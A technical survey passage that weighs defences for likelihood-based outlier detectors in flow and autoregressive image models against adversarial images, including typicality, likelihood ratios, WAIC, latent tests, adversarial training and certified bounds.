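A defender can replace the likelihood with a score that is harder to raise, or retrain the model so that small changes affect its likelihood less. Researchers designed most of the replacement scores to address the house-number problem and tested them on images that nobody had optimized. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published gradient attack on any of these scores for a flow or autoregressive image model. The adversarial training of Pope and colleagues was tested with an attack on the defended model itself, but that attack lowered the likelihood of photographs rather than raising that of outliers.

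Papers on these scores usually report the AUROC, the probability that a random outlier gets a more suspicious score than a random normal image. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two recent papers retest several older scores alongside a new one. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses a continuous flow trained with flow matching, while *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* uses Residual Flow and Glow. The table shows their results for models trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as outliers. The WAIC result for Glow is from Choi and colleagues, who proposed that score.

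| Score | Flow matching | Residual Flow | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.105 | 0.026 | 0.081 |
| Typicality | 0.790 | 0.887 | 0.493 |
| Likelihood ratio | – | 0.851 | 0.848 |
| Complexity correction | 0.782 | 0.794 | 0.872 |
| WAIC | 0.332 | – | 1.00 |
| Latent goodness of fit | 0.946 | – | – |
| Similarity-scaled noise | – | 0.992 | 0.977 |

Celebrity faces are harder to detect. In the two recent papers, every score in the table except the last stays below 0.74 on them.

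### Two-sided typicality tests

A typicality test rejects an image if its likelihood is too far from the average in either direction:

S(x) = |−log p(x) − H|

A typicality test accepts an image if its negative log-likelihood falls within a band around H, the average for the training images. An attacker can pass by running the usual gradient ascent on the likelihood and stopping once the score is inside the band. The attacker can also minimize (−log p(x) − H)², which moves the score toward H whether it starts above or below.

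For static and a budget of 8, the lower edge of the two-sided test adds no protection. That edge is below the photographs' average of 3.4 bits per dimension, and the counting limit keeps nearly all attacked static above 3.91, so the attack can't overshoot the band. The two-sided test may even be slightly weaker than a one-sided threshold. If both reject 5% of normal images, some of the images the two-sided test rejects have unusually high likelihoods, so its upper edge has to be looser.

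House-number images start above the band, so an attack has to lower their likelihood, which is easier than raising it. The contrast change used by Zhang and colleagues already does this without a gradient.

The typicality test also rejects simple photographs. When Bomatter and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 with house numbers, the images the test ranked as most suspicious were mainly simple photographs from CIFAR-10. They found the same weakness in Density of States Estimation (DoSE), which checks the likelihood, the base density and the volume term separately and combines the results. DoSE reached 0.802 on house numbers. To evade it, an attacker would have to bring three numbers into their usual ranges instead of one, and would have 3,072 pixel values to adjust.

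### Likelihood ratios and complexity correction

Ren and colleagues proposed in 2019 to compare the detector's model p with a background model p_b, trained on images in which random pixels have been altered. The score is

S(x) = −log p(x) + log p_b(x)

Both models assign higher likelihood to smooth images, so the effect of smoothness should largely cancel in the ratio. The ratio works for detecting house numbers under a CIFAR-10 model, but it can make detection much worse where the ordinary likelihood already works. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* reports that when Glow is trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, its ordinary likelihood has an AUROC of 0.99 and the ratio only 0.11.

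An attacker can also raise the ratio by lowering the likelihood under the background model. Under Glow, lowering a likelihood is far easier than raising one, although the attacker must keep the main model's likelihood from falling as much. The counting limit doesn't apply to the ratio, because p_b(x) can be arbitrarily small.

The attacker may also have to change the score by less. Suppose static scores 11 bits per dimension under the main model and 10.5 under the background model, while photographs score 3.4 and 3.6. To make static score like a photograph, the attacker has to change the difference between the two models' scores by 0.7 bits per dimension, compared with 7.6 for the likelihood alone. The part of the gradient that smooths the image cancels, but the attacker can still exploit the peculiarities of each trained network.

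Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor in place of the background model. If L(x) is the size of the compressed image in bits, the score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

An image of a house number compresses well, so the correction subtracts less and the image looks more suspicious. PNG compression has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow, but one who starts from static can ignore the compressor. PNG needs about 8 bits per value for static, and probably nearly as many after a change of 8 levels, because the static is still rough. For small photographs, it typically needs about 6.

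| Image | Glow, bits per dimension | PNG | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average photograph | 3.4 | 6 | −2.6 |
| Static before the attack | 11 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Static after the attack | 4.2 | 8 | −3.8 |

The corrected score rejects the original static but rates the attacked static as more normal than an average photograph. If this estimate of the PNG size is right, the existing attack on Glow's likelihood defeats the complexity correction without modification. Compressing the attacked image would check the estimate.

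The published results for complexity correction also disagree. For models trained on celebrity faces, with house numbers as outliers, Bomatter and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.077, while *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* reports 0.974 with Glow. The two papers report similar AUROCs for the uncorrected likelihood (0.179 and 0.129), so the difference may come from how they shrink or compress the images.

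### The ensemble score WAIC

Choi and colleagues train several models and penalize images on which they disagree. Their score, the Watanabe-Akaike Information Criterion (WAIC), is the average log-likelihood minus its variance across the models:

WAIC(x) = mean of log p_k(x) − variance of log p_k(x)

The CIFAR-10 experiment used five Glow models trained from different random starting values. A single Glow had an AUROC of only 0.075 for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, while WAIC separated them perfectly. For celebrity faces, WAIC raised the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.997.

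Bomatter and colleagues repeated the method with five flow-matching models and got 0.332 on house numbers. The variance was about the same for house numbers as for photographs, so it did little to tell them apart. They suspect that flow matching gives more stable likelihoods than Glow. If so, WAIC depends on an instability that better models might not have.

The units also matter, because WAIC subtracts a squared quantity, the variance, from an unsquared one, the mean. For a CIFAR-10 image, a log-likelihood advantage of 1 bit per dimension is 2,129 nats in total. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 46 nats, or 0.022 bits per dimension, the variance is about as large and cancels the whole advantage. If a program computes WAIC in bits per dimension instead, the same disagreement subtracts less than 0.0005, so the result is almost the same as the ensemble's average score.

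The adversarial results in Choi and colleagues' main table are for variational autoencoders trained on digits and on clothing. A one-step gradient attack on the autoencoder's approximate likelihood fooled a single model almost completely (AUROC 0 for digits and 0.001 for clothing). WAIC detected all the attacked images, but the attacker did not optimize WAIC. The table has no adversarial result for the five Glow models. It includes uniform and Gaussian noise for them, but a single Glow already rejects both.

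An attacker who has all five models can differentiate WAIC directly. Let L_k be the log-likelihood under model k, L̄ the average of the five and g_k the gradient of L_k. Then

∇WAIC = (1/5) Σ (1 − 2(L_k − L̄)) g_k

A model whose log-likelihood is below the average gets a large positive weight, and one more than half a nat above the average gets a negative weight, so the search brings the five values closer together as it raises them. Each step needs five backward passes instead of one.

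If the five gradients are unrelated and similar in size, a small signed step along their sum raises each model's log-likelihood by about 45% (1/√5) of what a step aimed at that model alone would gain. Related gradients would make the attack easier. An attack by Uesato and colleagues combined two goals and cut the detection rate of their PixelCNN from 99.7% to 0%, but it started from photographs. The counting limit still applies to WAIC, because the average of the log-likelihoods is never more than the logarithm of the average density, and subtracting the variance only lowers the score.

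WAIC also doesn't solve the problem of regions where density is high but samples are rare. Choi and colleagues fitted ten Gaussians to slightly different samples and found that WAIC, like the likelihood, was highest at the origin, so they call its success on real images puzzling.

### Goodness of fit in latent space

Bomatter and colleagues propose a new score that doesn't use the likelihood. A perfect flow turns normal images into standard Gaussian vectors, so the 3,072 latent values from a single normal image should look like independent draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian. One image is therefore enough for a statistical test.

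The first of their two statistics is the Anderson-Darling statistic, which sorts the latent values and compares them with the normal distribution:

A = −D − Σ ((2i − 1)/D) · [ln Φ(zᵢ) + ln(1 − Φ(z_{D+1−i}))]

Here D is the number of values, zᵢ is the i-th smallest and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z. A wrong mean, variance or shape increases A. The second statistic detects repeating patterns. It is the standard deviation of the strengths of the frequencies in the latent vector, divided by their mean. This ratio is about 1 for independent Gaussian values and higher when there are patterns. The detector compares each statistic with its values on normal images and uses the more unusual of the two.

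With CIFAR-10 as the normal set, the new score's AUROC is 0.946 for house numbers and 0.671 for celebrity faces. It averages 0.85 over 19 kinds of corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 0.59 for the likelihood. On photographs with added Gaussian noise, however, the likelihood separates perfectly and the new score reaches 0.91. The new score also flags some ordinary photographs with large plain backgrounds, because the flow fails to turn them into Gaussian noise.

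The method comes with a guarantee about false alarms. With n calibration images and a target rate of a, the true rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of those images, no more than

a + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n)

For the CIFAR-10 experiment, with 5,000 validation images, a target of 5% and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 20%. The measured rates were much closer to the target. The guarantee applies only to normal images and does not limit how many outliers go undetected.

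Bomatter and colleagues tested both statistics on other datasets and corrupted photographs, but not on images optimized to fool them. Both statistics have gradients almost everywhere, so an attacker can backpropagate through the differential equation to the pixels. Each step should take less computation than an attack on the same model's likelihood, because the attacker doesn't need the volume term.

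Passing both tests doesn't make a latent vector typical. If 3,072 Gaussian draws are sorted from smallest to largest absolute value and each is given a random sign, the Anderson-Darling statistic stays the same because it doesn't depend on order. The random signs also keep the second statistic close to 1. Yet Gaussian draws would almost never come out in this order. Bomatter and colleagues acknowledge that no single test can detect every form of dependence. A defender could add more tests, but it is unknown how many would be needed to stop an attack with a small budget.

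### Noise scaled by similarity

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* starts from the observation that noise lowers likelihood. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6 levels is enough for Glow to separate noisy house numbers from clean CIFAR-10 photographs almost perfectly. A detector doesn't know which images are outliers, so the method decides how much noise to add by comparing each image with the training set:

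1. Pass the image through a ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and keep its features.
2. Find the training image with the most similar features and call the cosine similarity λ.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ), on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.
4. Reject the image if the flow gives the noisy version a low likelihood.

An image with a similarity of 0.9 gets about 10 levels of noise, and one with 0.99 gets about 1. With a Residual Flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC is 0.992 for house numbers and 0.983 for celebrity faces.

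Most of this performance comes from the classifier. Without a flow, the similarity λ reaches 0.995 and 0.989. A variant in which the flow receives only the noise, not the image, reaches 0.994 and 0.988. The flow did help in a separate test with artificially weakened similarities, where it raised the AUROC from about 0.76 to between 0.78 and 0.82.

An attacker would therefore target the classifier's features. If a house number's features match those of a CIFAR-10 photograph, λ is close to 1, the method adds hardly any noise, and the flow accepts the image as it would have without the defence. *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* already matched the features of a smaller ResNet this way. Matching the features is enough to defeat the variant that scores only noise, whatever the image. To get past the full method, an image of static would also need a higher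 likelihood. The defence's own experiments use other datasets, corrupted digits and random noise, none of it optimized against the detector.

### Hybrid adversarial training

Pope and colleagues keep the likelihood as the score but change the training. In adversarial training, they attack each photograph in ten steps with a budget of 8, then train the flow to give the attacked version a high likelihood. Their hybrid training uses equal numbers of clean and attacked photographs. The table shows the average bits per dimension of photographs under the lowering attack for the two versions of Glow.

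| Budget | CIFAR-10, adversarial | CIFAR-10, hybrid | Bedrooms, adversarial | Bedrooms, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 32 | not reported | not reported | 7.7 | 8.1 |

An undefended Glow scores 3.4 on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and about 2 million under attack at a budget of 8. The hybrid model scores 3.6 and 5.9, which is a large improvement. The protection also holds for bedroom images attacked at four times the training budget. The evaluation attacks used 32 or 40 steps, more than in training, but Pope and colleagues don't report whether even more steps would do more damage.

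The hybrid Glow has a small loss on clean photographs of 0.2 bits per dimension, or about 600 bits per image. An equal mixture of one model for clean photographs and another for attacked ones scores within 1 bit per image of the better model for each, so the hybrid's loss comes from the network or its training rather than from having to model both kinds of image.

These tables cover only photographs. The examples of attacked static come from flows trained on clean images, and Pope and colleagues don't report what scores a retrained flow gives to static, before or after an attack.

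Their Gaussian analysis suggests what to expect. For photographs that follow a standard Gaussian in n dimensions, refitting the model to samples attacked with a change of length ε raises the variance from 1 to 1 + α, with

α = (2ε · E‖x‖ + ε²) / n

where E‖x‖ is again the average distance from the centre. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 60 levels, a budget of 8 corresponds to ε = 7.4, and the variance grows by a factor of 1.28.

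A wider Gaussian gives distant outliers a higher likelihood. An outlier twice as far from the centre as a typical photograph gains 0.46 bits per dimension, while the photographs lose 0.02, so the gap between them shrinks from 2.16 to 1.69. The gain from any attack shrinks by the same factor, because every difference in log-likelihood is divided by 1.28. This makes the scores look more stable, but the order of the images doesn't change, since the likelihood still depends only on distance from the centre. If the defender sets a new threshold that rejects 5% of clean photographs, the retrained detector in this model accepts and rejects exactly the same images as before, attacked or not.

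Pope and colleagues go further by multiplying the variance by 1 + α in every round, and prove that enough rounds make the likelihood as insensitive as one likes. This assumes that each round attacks the images produced by the previous one, with a budget that grows in proportion to their spread. If each round starts from the original images, the strongest attack is the same every time, so the variance stays at 1 + α. They also show that the training doesn't help against a single fixed change applied to all images, because this only shifts the mean of the fitted Gaussian.

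The training can make detection worse when pixels are correlated. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels, the variance is 180 along the direction in which they differ. A lowering attack with a budget of 8 mostly changes the difference and raises that variance to about 550. Along this direction, training on the attacked pairs moves the static pair (180, 60) from 19.5 nats below the photographs' average log-likelihood to 6.4 nats below. Ordinary differences in brightness affect the log-likelihood as much as before, so static stands out less among them. Hybrid training would raise the variance about half as much, to 365.

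To accept attacked photographs as well as clean ones under the hybrid Glow, a defender needs a threshold of around 5.9 bits per dimension. The counting limit for static is below that threshold, at 5.68, when an attack can change each value by at most two levels, so the limit no longer rules out such an attack.

One could also train against the raising attack by attacking static during training and penalizing the flow when the likelihood rises. But RealNVP models trained to reject one outlier dataset still accepted others, so this training might protect only against attacks that start from static.

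### Smoothing the data

Adding Gaussian noise to the training images removes very steep slopes from the density that the model should learn. Let p be the distribution of photographs and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The density of a noisy image y is

p_σ(y) = average over photographs x of N(y; x, σ²I)

Differentiating its logarithm gives

∇ log p_σ(y) = (E[x | y] − y) / σ²

This is a rearrangement of Tweedie's formula, where E[x | y] is the average clean photograph given y. Pixel values lie between 0 and 255, so each entry of E[x | y] − y is at most 255 in absolute value, and each entry of the gradient is at most 255/σ². Changing each value by at most ε levels therefore raises the log-likelihood by at most 255ε/σ² nats per value, or 368ε/σ² bits.

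| Noise σ, levels | Largest possible gain for a budget of 8, bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,943 |
| 6.4 | 72 |
| 20 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 1.2 |

The gap between static and photographs under the undefended Glow was 7.6 bits per dimension. The cap falls below this gap only when the noise reaches about 20 levels, three times as much as TarFlow uses for image quality. The cap is loose because it is calculated as if every pixel value were 255 levels from its expected value.

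A static image's distance from the photographs protects the detector better than the cap does. If every possible photograph differs from the static image by at least 50 levels in root-mean-square terms, an attack with a budget of 8 leaves a difference of at least 42. With noise of 6.4 levels, the exact density p_σ gives the attacked image at least 35 bits per dimension. Noisy photographs average at most 7.7, which is the entropy of the clean photographs plus that of the noise. A detector with the exact smoothed density would therefore easily reject the attacked image.

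The trained network only approximates that density. Its training images had noise of around 6.4 levels and were not 42 levels away from every photograph, so neither the cap nor the distance argument applies to its output on such distant images. *Improved Autoregressive Modeling with Distribution Smoothing* took the idea for its smoothed PixelCNN++ from a defence for classifiers but used it to generate better images, so its results don't show whether smoothing protects a detector from attacked outliers.

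### Certified bounds

A certificate proves that no change within a set budget can make a detector accept a given outlier. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published one for a likelihood detector based on a deep flow or autoregressive model. The counting limit comes close, but it applies to random static as a whole, not to any particular image.

Randomized smoothing, which gives certificates for classifiers, would also work here in principle. The detector adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and records how often the model accepts the result. If it accepts a fraction q of the noisy versions of the original outlier, then after any change of Euclidean length ℓ it accepts at most

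Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ℓ/σ)

In the worst case, the model accepts every input on one side of a plane and the attacker moves straight toward that plane. The formula doesn't depend on any property of the network, so it holds for Glow even where Glow is numerically unstable.

The difficulty is the number of pixels, since a budget of 8 on each of 3,072 values allows a change of length 443. If the noise has a standard deviation of 64 levels and the model accepts one noisy version in a million, the bound on the acceptance rate after the attack is 98.5%, which is too high to be useful. For a budget of 1, the bound is 0.005%, a meaningful guarantee. But establishing a rate of one in a million takes about three million evaluations of the model for each image, and noise of 64 levels hides so much of a photograph that the detector might no longer recognize normal images.
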